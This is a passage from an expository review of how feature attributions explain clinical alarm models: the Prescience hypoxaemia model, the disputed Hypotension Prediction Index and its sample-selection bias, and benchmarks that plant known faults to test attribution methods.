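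Overlapping signals cause another problem. Airway pressure and tidal volume often change together when a lung becomes harder to inflate, so the imitation model can predict an anaesthetist's estimate from either one, regardless of which she looked at. Shapley values can likewise divide credit arbitrarily among correlated inputs, as Wang, Song and Wang (2026) note in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*.

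### Oxygen saturation

The most striking disagreement was over SpO2. Prescience depended strongly on its recent pattern, whereas the anaesthetists, according to the imitation model, gave other factors such as end-tidal carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure about as much weight as SpO2. The survey alone would not have shown this, because the merged list ranks SpO2 first, as Prescience does.

Some of the difference may come from the choice of cases. The team tested the anaesthetists only on moments when SpO2 had stayed at 95 per cent or above for the previous ten minutes, so they saw little variation in it. Prescience's training data also included moments with readings of 93 or 94 per cent, where a small further fall counts as hypoxaemia. If the figures for its reliance on SpO2 include such moments, that alone would make them higher. Recalculating the figures on the 523 test moments would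 show whether the choice of cases affected them.

There is good independent evidence that relying on SpO2 was reasonable. Erion, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*, trained a network on only the past hour of SpO2, with one reading per minute. On the 523 moments, it had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.659 for anaesthetists who could see everything on record. Evidently, even readings that looked safe helped predict what would happen next.

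The model was therefore probably not at fault. The anaesthetists seem to have used SpO2 too little in the test, and Erion and colleagues wonder whether they would have done better with less of the other data. This doesn't show that anaesthetists neglect SpO2 in practice. Erion and colleagues also point out that anaesthetists train to look after unconscious patients, which is a different skill from forecasting hypoxaemia.

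### Lung disease and asthma

For the risk before surgery, the anaesthetists' merged list ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth, but neither was important in Prescience's predictions. In a footnote, Lundberg and colleagues attribute this to the hospitals' anaesthesia records, which did not capture these conditions well.

Poor recording can hide a real risk factor. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have lung disease, and 30 per cent of them become hypoxaemic, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. If the records mention the disease in only 20 of the 100, the other 80 are grouped with the 900 patients who don't have it, and the average risk in that group is 11.6 per cent. This is below the overall average of 12 per cent, so a model would treat a missing entry as slightly lowering the risk. A faithful attribution would show the missing entry lowering the risk even for the 80 patients with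 unrecorded lung disease, whose true risk is 30 per cent.

The anaesthetists were probably right in this disagreement, and the attribution may well have described the model accurately. The error came from the data, so neither another attribution method nor retraining on the same records would correct it. Someone would have to read a sample of patients' full histories, fill in the missing diagnoses, and check whether patients with lung disease become hypoxaemic more often than Prescience predicts.

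Poorly recorded conditions can also affect the model through other inputs. Prescience's real-time risk rose when end-tidal carbon dioxide fell below 35 mmHg. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that low readings may partly reflect chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, though they may also come from too much ventilation. If they are right about lung disease, some of the risk attributed to carbon dioxide reflects a diagnosis missing from the record.

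Anaesthetist 2 listed *rising* carbon dioxide as a warning sign, while the preprint emphasises the danger of *low* carbon dioxide. Both views could be correct, since carbon dioxide builds up when a patient breathes too little, and a blocked airway can lower the reading. Comparing only importance rankings would miss this disagreement and count carbon dioxide as a match. Asking clinicians whether high or low readings worry them would be an easy improvement.

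### The hospital as a risk factor

The initial model also relied on which of the two hospitals was treating the patient, a factor that none of the anaesthetists had listed. One hospital was a major trauma centre, and Lundberg and colleagues think its injured patients were more prone to hypoxaemia. The choice of hospital had almost no importance in the real-time model, presumably because signals from the patient made that information unnecessary.

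Here the attribution was useful to a developer because it exposed a shortcut. Patients at the trauma centre are at higher risk on average, but being treated there does not indicate a particular patient's condition. Someone having a routine operation there would get a higher predicted risk because of other people's injuries. The anaesthetists were not wrong to omit the hospital from their lists, since they were asked about patients.

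Measuring Prescience's accuracy could not reveal this problem, because the test procedures came from the same two hospitals as the training procedures, and the shortcut works equally well on both. Testing at a new hospital would be more informative. *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) included such an external validation for a model of hypoxaemia in children. Deleting the hospital's name from the inputs would probably not be enough, because Prescience's raw data also include the operating room's location, which could identify the hospital. Recording how badly each patient is injured and retraining the model with that information would be a better fix.

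### How accuracy changes the argument

How to interpret these disagreements depends on whether the model predicts better than the anaesthetists. The table shows the AUROC for both prediction tests.

| Who made the prediction | Before surgery | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

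Anaesthetists who saw Prescience's risk estimate and explanation did slightly worse than Prescience alone. According to Lundberg and colleagues, this means that when they moved their estimate away from the model's, they were more often wrong than right.

A model that predicts better than the anaesthetists must use information they neglect or weigh the same information differently. Some disagreement is therefore expected and is weak evidence against the model. Wang and colleagues, however, treat reliance on features that contradict established physiology as a sign of a poor model. The two views are compatible because they apply to different kinds of disagreement. Relying heavily on SpO2 to predict SpO2 contradicts nothing in physiology, and Erion and colleagues' result supports it. Relying on the hospital as an input is more worrying because it may not improve accuracy elsewhere.

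The test also can't show that the explanations made the anaesthetists more accurate. The anaesthetists saw the risk and the explanation together, and no group saw the risk alone. Copying Prescience's risk estimate would have raised their AUROC to 0.81. Wang and colleagues report that no prospective trial has yet compared AI with and without explanations on outcomes around surgery. When the final version, *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018), appeared, the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) reported that the team still planned to refine the system before hospitals could use it in operating rooms.

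### Treatments that record clinicians' concern

The model's superior accuracy calls for more caution because hospital records contain what clinicians did as well as how the patient was. Clinicians act when they are worried, so a drug or ventilator setting can predict hypoxaemia because it is a sign that the anaesthetist already expected it.

Prescience's predicted risk of hypoxaemia rose when inspired oxygen was below 40 per cent, as one would expect, but it also rose at high levels. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the rise at high levels could be due to differences between patients that the model did not fully account for. Anaesthetists may give more oxygen to patients they are worried about.

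Suppose the anaesthetist has good reason to worry in 100 out of 1,000 moments. The risk of hypoxaemia is 30 per cent in those moments and 2 per cent in the rest. Extra oxygen halves these risks, to 15 and 1 per cent. The anaesthetist gives it in 80 of the 100 worrying moments and 20 of the other 900.

| | Moments | Expected cases of hypoxaemia | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra oxygen | 100 | 12.2 | 12.2% |
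| No extra oxygen | 900 | 23.6 | 2.6% |

Extra oxygen halves every patient's risk, yet the risk is nearly five times as high among those who receive it. A model without data on what worried the anaesthetist will learn to associate extra oxygen with higher risk. A faithful attribution will then show that extra oxygen raised the predicted risk, and a reader who took this for advice would turn the oxygen down and double the patient's risk.

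Inspired oxygen is seventh on the anaesthetists' merged list, so a high attribution would count as agreement even if the model used it only as a sign of the anaesthetists' concern. Lundberg and colleagues infer that a large portion of the predicted events may be preventable, because about 20 per cent of Prescience's predicted risk came from drugs and settings that anaesthetists control. That doesn't follow if anaesthetists chose some of those drugs and settings in response to danger, as they may with inspired oxygen.

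How often staff take measurements can also reveal concern, because they may check a patient more often when something seems wrong. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts deaths in hospital after surgery. For each signal, the model has an extra input that records whether anyone entered a value in each five-minute interval. The paper interprets its attributions as showing what the model depends on, and explicitly not what causes death.

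Treatment can also make an important factor look unimportant. If anaesthetists notice every sharp rise in airway pressure and correct it within a minute, hypoxaemia will rarely follow, and the model will learn to associate a rise with little risk. The anaesthetists would still be right to rank it highly, because it is harmless only if they respond. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that Prescience predicts what happens under normal care rather than what would happen if nobody acted. They cite an earlier proposal to remove treated cases from the training data, but could not identify every intervention in their own data. They hope that clear explanations will let anaesthetists notice when a prediction is based on their own actions. This is plausible for an anaesthetist who has just turned up the oxygen, but much less so for someone reading a table of average importances.

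Part of Prescience's advantage over the five anaesthetists may therefore have come from the judgement of the anaesthetists who treated the patients. The five could also see the recorded treatments but may have used them less. Erion and colleagues' network had no direct access to drugs or settings and still did better than the anaesthetists, so the treating anaesthetists' judgement is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Retraining Prescience without the drug and setting inputs and repeating the test on the same 523 moments would show how much of its accuracy depends on them.

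## The Hypotension Prediction Index and the dispute over what it measures

Unlike Prescience, which was a research system, the Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial alarm for low blood pressure, sold by the American company Edwards Lifesciences. It uses the arterial pressure waveform (the rise and fall of pressure with each heartbeat) to produce a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk that mean arterial pressure will soon fall below 65 mmHg and stay there for at least a minute. The monitor sounds an alert when the score reaches 85. If the score stays that high for 40 seconds, the monitor displays a pop-up message suggesting treatment.

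Feras Hatib and colleagues introduced the index in 2018. According to *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022), Hatib's team examined 3,022 features of the waveform and about 2.6 million combinations. They put 23 of these into a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability. In an external test, the index predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.95. The company keeps the 23 features secret.

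The index is supposed to predict hypotension before the mean pressure falls. Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Hatib and other Edwards employees, say in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* that it detects changes in the body's compensatory mechanisms. When a patient loses blood, for example, the vessels tighten and the heart works harder, which can hold the pressure up for a while. These responses might be visible in the shape of each pulse. Critics argue that the index mostly repeats the mean pressure, which is already on the monitor.

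### How the developers chose their samples

The criticism starts from the way Hatib and colleagues selected moments for training and testing:

1. They found every stretch of at least a minute with a mean pressure below 65. They took the moments 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier as positive samples, whatever the pressure was then.
2. They found 30-minute stretches in which the mean pressure stayed above 75 throughout, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension. They took the midpoint of each as a negative sample.
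3. They left out everything else.

Every training sample with a pressure below 75 is therefore positive. Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London (2022), in *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care*, give the example of a patient whose pressure is 70 now and 80 in fifteen minutes, which could easily happen in an operating theatre but never appears in the training data.

Suppose a hospital records 1,000 moments during surgery, and hypotension follows 100 of them. The selection rule removes all 140 low-pressure moments that were not followed by hypotension. It also removes 260 of the high-pressure moments, because the pressure fell to 75 or lower at some point in the surrounding half hour.

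| Current mean pressure | Hypotension follows | No hypotension | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moments, 65–75 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| All moments, above 75 | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| Selected moments, 65–75 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Selected moments, above 75 | 40 | 500 | 7% |

An alarm that sounds whenever the pressure is 75 or lower catches 60 of the 100 events either way, but its specificity, the share of harmless moments when it stays silent, rises from 84 to 100 per cent.

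The selection also hides the value of other evidence. Suppose a pulse shape appears in 50 of the 60 low-pressure moments that lead to hypotension, but in only 20 of the 140 that don't. In the full data, a low-pressure patient with this shape has a 71 per cent risk, and one without it has an 8 per cent risk. In the selected data, the risk is 100 per cent with or without the shape, so the shape doesn't help a model predict hypotension in these patients. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) argue in their position paper *CON* that this selection bias may have forced the index to learn almost exclusively from mean pressure.

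The index's published accuracy curve made Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspicious. At one threshold, the index caught more than 60 per cent of hypotensive events with a specificity of about 100 per cent, so a score above that threshold would almost never be a false alarm. In their simulation, the selection rule raised the AUROC of current pressure from 0.75 to 0.93. Wijeysundera and colleagues also cite a French study of real patients, which predicted pressure by extending a straight line through two earlier readings. A similar selection rule raised that method's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.88.

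The critics could test only pressure, not the index's secret formula, so none of this proves that the index is biased. The developers' external test could not have revealed such a bias, because they chose its samples by the same rule. For a similar reason, Prescience's accuracy tests did not reveal its reliance on the hospital.

### The index against plain pressure

Enevoldsen and Vistisen proposed measuring the index's added value by subtracting the AUROC of current mean pressure from that of the index. Two studies with authors from Edwards allow this comparison, with opposite results. Vistisen, one of the later critics, co-wrote the earlier study, *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index* (Davies and colleagues, 2020).

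| Study | Minutes ahead | Index | Mean pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 255 patients | 5 | 0.926 | 0.807 |
| | 10 | 0.895 | 0.754 |
| | 15 | 0.879 | 0.722 |
| 2024, 2,022 patients | 5 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| | 10 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| | 15 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not explain the index's large lead in the 2020 paper, because the paper gives too little detail about how it selected samples. The 2024 figures are more trustworthy because they come from a *forward* analysis, which takes each reliable reading outside a hypotensive spell and checks whether hypotension follows, without excluding pressures between 65 and 75 mmHg. However, the main analysis left out periods in which a sudden rise in pressure suggested treatment.

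The 2024 study, partly a reply to the critics, supports both sides. Switching from the old selection rule to the forward analysis lowered the index's AUROC only from 0.957 to 0.923 at five minutes and from 0.929 to 0.926 at fifteen. The old rule therefore inflated measured accuracy far less than the simulation might suggest. Davies and colleagues conclude that the index is highly useful for predicting hypotension. But mean pressure alone predicted it at least as well at all three horizons, so the index's accuracy is not evidence that it uses anything beyond mean pressure.

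Mulder and colleagues (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, compared the index with pressure-based methods in 100 surgical patients. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, report a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and mean arterial pressure in that group, which they call the "mirror effect". They add that the index rises above 85 once mean arterial pressure falls to about 71–73 mmHg.

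Davies and colleagues report a looser relation, with mean pressure explaining 77 per cent of the variation in the index (an R² of 0.77). The other 23 per cent need not reflect information from the waveform, because R² usually measures the fit of a straight line, and a curved relation lowers it. For example, if pressures of 65, 75, 85, 95 and 105 always gave scores of 95, 50, 5, 1 and 0, pressure would determine the score completely and the rank correlation would be −1, but R² would be only 0.82.

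### The 40-second rule

An index can have the same AUROC as mean arterial pressure and still give more useful alerts. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, looked for this advantage in 91 operations in Amsterdam. Staff could not see the index during these operations, so they could not respond to an alert by preventing the hypotension it predicted, which would have made a correct alert look false.

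| Alert | Hypotension follows the alert | Events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Index at least 85 for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Index at least 85, immediate | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72, immediate | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% |

The index's pop-up appears twice as reliable as an ordinary pressure alarm mostly because it waits 40 seconds, which filters out brief dips. With the same wait, a pressure alarm gave as much warning and was nearly as reliable. The remaining gap of about five percentage points might reflect information from the waveform or a slightly different trade-off between false alarms and missed events.

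Rellum and colleagues still defend the index on practical grounds. Current monitors don't offer a pressure alarm with a 40-second wait, nobody has tested one in a trial, and the index also indicates urgency. They also object that a high correlation doesn't establish timing, since the index could rise a minute before the pressure falls and still correlate strongly with it. They are right about correlation, but an index that reliably rose before the pressure fell should predict hypotension better than current pressure does, and in the 2024 comparison it didn't.

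### What the trials can settle

Randomised trials have given mixed results. Wijeysundera and colleagues count three, with 267 patients in total, in which using the index reduced hypotension, and one with 214 patients in which it didn't. One of the three, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa and colleagues, 2021), studied 99 patients. Median hypotension, averaged over the operation, was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. The patients in the index group also had more high blood pressure, which suggests overtreatment. In the 214-patient trial, anaesthetists often didn't act on the alerts, possibly because the warning time was short and the treatment instructions were complex, according to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*.

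Michard and colleagues report that a later trial of more than 900 patients, the first large enough to measure effects on health, found no reduction in kidney injury, other complications or deaths.

Even a successful trial would not show that the index detects failing compensation, because the control groups received usual care and an alarm at 72 mmHg might also have prompted staff to treat earlier. A trial of the index against such an alarm would be much more informative. Michard and colleagues said in 2025 that studies comparing the two were under way. Neither their review nor Rellum and colleagues' study reports a version of the index retrained on unrestricted data.

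### A faithful map of a simple model

Suppose the company released an attribution for one alert that gave nearly all the credit to current mean pressure. On the evidence so far, this would more probably be an accurate description of a simple model than a failure of the attribution method. But an anaesthetist who had read that the index detects failing compensation might conclude that the method had failed, because she would expect credit to go to the shape of the pulse, such as how steeply pressure rises at the start of each beat.

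A low mean pressure is real evidence of the patient's condition, so it isn't a shortcut here. The mistake was to train the model on data that made low pressure look like conclusive evidence. Replacing the attribution method would not help, and retraining on the same samples would produce much the same model.

An anaesthetist who hadn't read the company's description might well mark mean pressure as the most important evidence. The attribution would then match her judgement almost perfectly, and neither she nor the researchers would learn that the index might add nothing to what the monitor already shows.

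Masking stretches of the waveform would not distinguish between the two explanations, because mean pressure and pulse shape come from the same trace. If a trace averages 90 mmHg, replacing a typical fifth of it with zeros lowers the mean to 72 mmHg. An index that followed mean pressure would then rise to about 85, regardless of the pulse shape in the masked stretch.

### The fixed-pressure test

A better test changes one property while holding the other constant. An arterial trace p(t) is the sum of its mean and its shape:

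p(t) = m + s(t)

Here m is the mean pressure, and s(t) is the rise and fall around it, which averages zero. The first half of the test keeps m and replaces s(t) with s(t) from other recordings, some from stable patients and some from patients who were about to become hypotensive. The second half keeps s(t) and raises or lowers m. The table shows what two hypothetical indices would score.

| Mean pressure | Source of the shape | Index that uses only pressure | Index that uses only shape |
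|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Stable patient | 86 | 20 |
| 72 | Patient about to deteriorate | 86 | 90 |
| 90 | Stable patient | 10 | 20 |
| 90 | Patient about to deteriorate | 10 | 90 |

In ordinary recordings, low pressure tends to occur with a worrying waveform shape, and normal pressure with a healthy one. The two indices score these combinations similarly, so correlations and AUROCs may not distinguish the indices. The edited recordings add low pressure with a healthy shape and normal pressure with a worrying shape, which the indices score very differently.

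Adding a constant to a pressure recording raises the peak and trough of each pulse along with the mean, so the index could be responding to any of the three. Large shifts would also create unrealistic inputs, because real pulses change shape as pressure changes. Each pair of recordings should also have the same pressure over the previous few minutes, in case some of the 23 features depend on its trend.

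Using unedited recordings would avoid unrealistic inputs. Researchers could collect moments when the mean pressure was 74 mmHg and had changed in a similar way beforehand, then check whether hypotension followed more often when the index was higher. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the index added nothing at that pressure. This would be weaker evidence about what the index uses, since the patients would differ in other ways. But it would show whether the index helps an anaesthetist predict hypotension when the pressure is already known, which matters more to them in practice.

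None of the validation studies described here reports running the edited test. Davies and colleagues came close to the unedited test by calculating the range of index values at each whole-number pressure, but the range alone doesn't show whether the higher values were better warnings. Rellum and colleagues found a range of pressures at the same index value, and suggest that the index may be detecting changes in the waveform. That is possible, but irrelevant fluctuations in the 23 features would also produce a range.

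The manufacturer could probably test the index on edited waveforms quickly. Some validation studies have already calculated the index from stored waveforms, so the same software could process edited ones, as long as its artefact filter didn't reject them.

### Hypotension models led by recent pressure

Feature attributions for hypotension models often rank blood pressure first. Michard and colleagues cite a review of 21 machine-learning studies in which mean pressure was often the most important predictor. *Dynamic machine-learning model for early prediction of intraoperative hypotension* (Long, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) shows that this can happen without the index's selection rule. The model used cuff readings taken every five minutes to predict whether the next mean pressure would be below 65 mmHg. Its training data came from 702 operations and included moments when pressure was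 low but hypotension did not follow.

They compared four types of model, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.842 to 0.857, and explained each with SHAP. Current pressure ranked first in the random forest and logistic regression, while recent time below 70 mmHg ranked first in extra trees and XGBoost. All four models therefore relied mainly on recent pressure. The team also retrained models on smaller sets of inputs.

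| Inputs | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Current pressure only | 0.823 |
| Current and recent pressures | 0.845 |
| All inputs | 0.857 |
| All except current pressure | 0.858 |
| All except recent time at low pressure | 0.845 |

Removing current pressure from the inputs made no difference, even though SHAP ranked it first in two of the models. This doesn't make the attribution wrong, because the retrained model could still use the current reading. Long and colleagues point out that several other inputs contain it, including the drop from the patient's baseline.

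Unlike the index in the 2024 comparison, the full model outperforms current pressure, by 0.034. About two thirds of this gain comes from adding the earlier pressure readings. Long and colleagues therefore describe their model as mainly following recent pressure rather than independently forecasting the patient's physiology.

They also ran something close to the unedited fixed-pressure test by calculating the random forest's AUROC within bands of current pressure. It was 0.661 between 65 and 69 mmHg, 0.686 between 70 and 74, and 0.814 at 75 or above. Current pressure varies little within the two narrow bands, so much of the accuracy there must come from other inputs, including earlier pressures. The top band is wide enough that current pressure can still account for much of the accuracy in it.

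Long and colleagues also found that in 15.7 per cent of the steps from one reading to the next, the predicted risk rose even though the pressure had also risen. They suggest that mismatches between risk and pressure may reveal an impending collapse early. They could check whether the model ever gives a warning that the pressure doesn't by comparing how often hypotension followed these steps with how often it followed steps from similar pressures at which the predicted risk fell.

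## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

Nobody outside Edwards Lifesciences could tell whether an attribution for the Hypotension Prediction Index was right, because the formula is secret. Researchers who build their own models can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. They plant a cue in the training data, or put all the useful information in a few known cells, and check that the trained model depends on it. If an attribution then points somewhere else, they can tell it is wrong without asking a clinician to judge it.

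### Synthetic signals with known important cells

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, created 70 data sets of artificial signals. Each example has 50 signals over 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. Some cells are *informative* and the others contain only noise. In most of the data sets, the majority of cells are noise. In a typical data set, they added 1 to every informative cell if the example belonged to the positive class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the negative class. Informative cells made up more than 35 per cent of the total in some data sets and less than 5 per cent in others.

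They trained four kinds of network and explained them with ten attribution methods, reporting results only for networks that were more than 95 per cent accurate. The methods usually found the right time steps, but within those steps they tended to give high attributions to nearly all the signals, including pure noise, and in many cases did little better than a random ranking.

On an intensive-care record, a method with this weakness might correctly identify 10:05 as an important time but highlight every measurement recorded then, including blood pressure and temperature. A clinician who had marked the 10:05 blood pressure would find it highlighted, even though the method had not distinguished it from the other measurements.

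The table gives results for a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned pattern detectors along the recording. The first score in each pair measures how well the method finds the informative cells (higher is better). The second is the area under the accuracy curve in a deletion test (lower is better, because it means accuracy fell faster). DeepSHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines.

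| Method | Block in a fixed place | Block that moves between examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 / 68.30 | 0.288 / 94.05 |
| Saliency | 0.331 / 64.90 | 0.225 / 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 / 64.00 | 0.241 / 92.90 |
| Saliency with rescaling | 0.399 / 62.20 | 0.335 / 84.00 |

For the fixed block, the deletion test ranks the first three methods in the reverse order of how well they find informative cells. The differences are small, but Ismail and colleagues report that in most cases the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. Unrealistic inputs probably do not explain this, because the researchers generated the data themselves and could draw the replacement values from the same distribution.

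A more likely explanation is that a network doesn't need all the informative cells. If the noise is independent from cell to cell and has a standard deviation of 1, a network that averages just three informative cells will be right about 96 per cent of the time. A faithful attribution for that network would highlight those three cells and miss hundreds of other informative cells, so it would have low recall but do very well on the deletion test. Low precision is harder to reconcile with a faithful attribution, because the noise cells contain nothing useful, but a network might respond to noise by mistake. Replacing those cells with fresh noise and checking whether the score changes would show whether it does.

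Precision and recall depended more on the network than on the attribution method. The maps showed the informative cells much more clearly when the network treated the whole recording as a picture. An attribution method that fails on one kind of alarm model may therefore work on another.

Ismail and colleagues proposed the rescaling in the last row of the table as a remedy. It masks one whole time step at a time and measures how much the attribution map changes. For the steps that matter most, it then does the same with one signal at a time and multiplies the two results. The rescaling improved saliency on both data sets, but it takes far more computation. If a tenth of the 50 steps go through to the second stage, the method needs about 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 maps to explain one example.

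### Features that no single cell contains

Each informative cell in those data sets contains part of the answer. Heart rate, however, depends on the time between beats, which no single reading contains.

In *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi tested attribution methods on features of this kind. They ran ten simulated experiments, most of them with signals made by adding sine waves. In four, the class depended on whether the series contained a distinctive shape filling a fifth of its length. In the other six, it depended on the dominant wave's frequency, phase (how far along its cycle it starts) or amplitude. They explained the networks with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP, and examined the attention weights of one network.

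The maps were not interpretable when the class depended on one of the wave's properties. The team's earlier workshop paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, describes this as a systematic failure and includes trends among the affected features.

A standard convolutional network classified 96 per cent of examples correctly by frequency and by phase, so it had evidently learned the feature and the maps failed to show it. An LSTM, a network that reads a series one step at a time, classified only 52 per cent correctly by phase, and no attribution method could have found a phase shift that the network had not learned.

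An unhelpful map can still be faithful, though. If a network uses the frequency of a wave that runs through the whole series, every part of the series contributes a little, and a map that highlights all of it is correct. The map is unhelpful because scores for time steps can't show that the frequency was too high.

Masking can give even more misleading results for an irregular rhythm. Suppose a toy alarm scores a heart trace by the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes, in seconds. A strip has five spikes, separated by 0.6, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.9 seconds. The average interval is 0.8 seconds, a normal rate of 75 beats a minute. The strip scores 0.16, while a perfectly regular rhythm would score 0.

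| Masked spike | Remaining intervals (seconds) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 1.0, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.16 |
| First | 1.0, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Second | 1.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.6, 1.7, 0.9 | 0.46 |
| Fourth | 0.6, 1.0, 1.6 | 0.41 |
| Fifth | 0.6, 1.0, 0.7 | 0.17 |

Masking any of the three middle spikes merges two intervals into a long one and makes the rhythm look more irregular. All three therefore get negative attributions, as if they were evidence against the alarm. Moving the spikes until they are evenly spaced would lower the score to 0 and show that the alarm responds to uneven spacing.

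Similarly, Schröder and colleagues recommend comparing the series with one that closely resembles it from the other class when heat maps are uninformative. In their amplitude and phase experiments, such pairs correctly showed a higher peak or a shifted wave. A developer who already suspects heart rate can also calculate it first and give it to the model as an input, which can then receive its own attribution.

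Frehr and colleagues took a third approach in 2026, masking frequencies at particular times. In each test signal, they hid one of the 12 telephone keypad tones, each a pair of frequencies, in one of ten time frames. They added noise and up to four decoy frequencies, some as loud as the real ones. The correct explanation was therefore two of the 330 time-frequency cells. On average, 97.0 per cent of the two cells ranked highest by their own method, XACT, were correct, compared with 93.3 per cent for a rival that masks frequencies at random and 83.6 per cent for layer-wise relevance propagation.

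These results are excellent, but each tone falls into one frequency cell, while a heartbeat's sharp spike spreads over many frequencies. For real recordings, Frehr and colleagues used windows one twentieth as long as the signal. On a ten-second ECG strip, such a window lasts half a second and separates frequencies only in steps of 2 Hz, or 120 beats a minute. An analyst would need much longer windows to study heart rate.

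For the real recordings, which included brain waves from sleeping people, nobody knew the right answer, and no method was best on every measure. *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) splits signals from wearable devices into named components, such as gravity and movement in an accelerometer trace. Its method removes as many components as it can while keeping the change in the model's output within a set limit. The paper applies the method to several tasks, including epileptic seizure detection. This is a promising way to explain features that no single time step contains, but a planted fault would be a stricter test of whether the method identifies the right component.

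### Random weights

Older tests on images planted cruder faults. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input. This destroyed what the network had learned, so an attribution that explains the network should change greatly. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training examples.

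Saliency and Grad-CAM passed the test with randomized layers. Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, each produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without a network.

When the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but when they included the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The method's attributions partly depend on the input itself, so an untrained network's map of an ECG could still peak at the QRS complexes, and a cardiologist who saw only the strength of the colours might approve of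 it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity check depends on the task. If a picture has one object on a plain background, a method may highlight that object for both a trained and an untrained network. The study therefore used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise and passed, as did ordinary gradients.

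Wagner and colleagues' ECG experiment, described earlier, used a similar design, with networks that predicted the heights of different waves in the same heartbeat. For an alarm, both designs are more informative than tests with random weights, because a developer needs to distinguish between two working models that use different evidence.

### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers. They also showed 54 people the predictions and attribution maps of a model that recognised dog breeds, and asked them to rate whether they would recommend it for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A model with no planted fault got median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the attribution method.

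| Planted fault | What the attributions showed | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Each class always has the same kind of background | The background was important | Median ratings of 2 to 3, and some people still recommended the model |
| 10 per cent of training labels are wrong | Almost the same maps as with correct labels | Median ratings of 1 to 2, mainly because of the predictions |
| Some weights are reset | No change for some methods when later layers were reset | Rejected the model |
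| Test images are unlike the training images | In some settings, maps like those of a model trained on such images | Rejected the model |

For the first fault, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97 per cent of backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background. Most people noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet they were less willing to reject this model than the other faulty ones. A nurse or doctor might also notice an odd map and still trust an alarm that is usually right.

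The evidence that the attributions found the shortcut is weaker than it looks. In one comparison, the researchers ran each attribution method on the background alone and used the result as part of the correct answer. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 out of 1, but a method that always outlines the bamboo could score well even if its output didn't depend on the network. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82, almost the same as saliency's 0.83. A stricter test would be to apply the methods to a second network, trained without the shortcut, on the same pictures and check that they no longer mark the background as important.

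In a real investigation, nobody knows which shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), also co-written by Adebayo, concludes that attributions often confirm a shortcut people already suspect but are poor at revealing an unexpected one. The study planted artefacts in images. The attribution methods did especially badly at detecting artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, and sometimes suggested that a model used an artefact when it did not.

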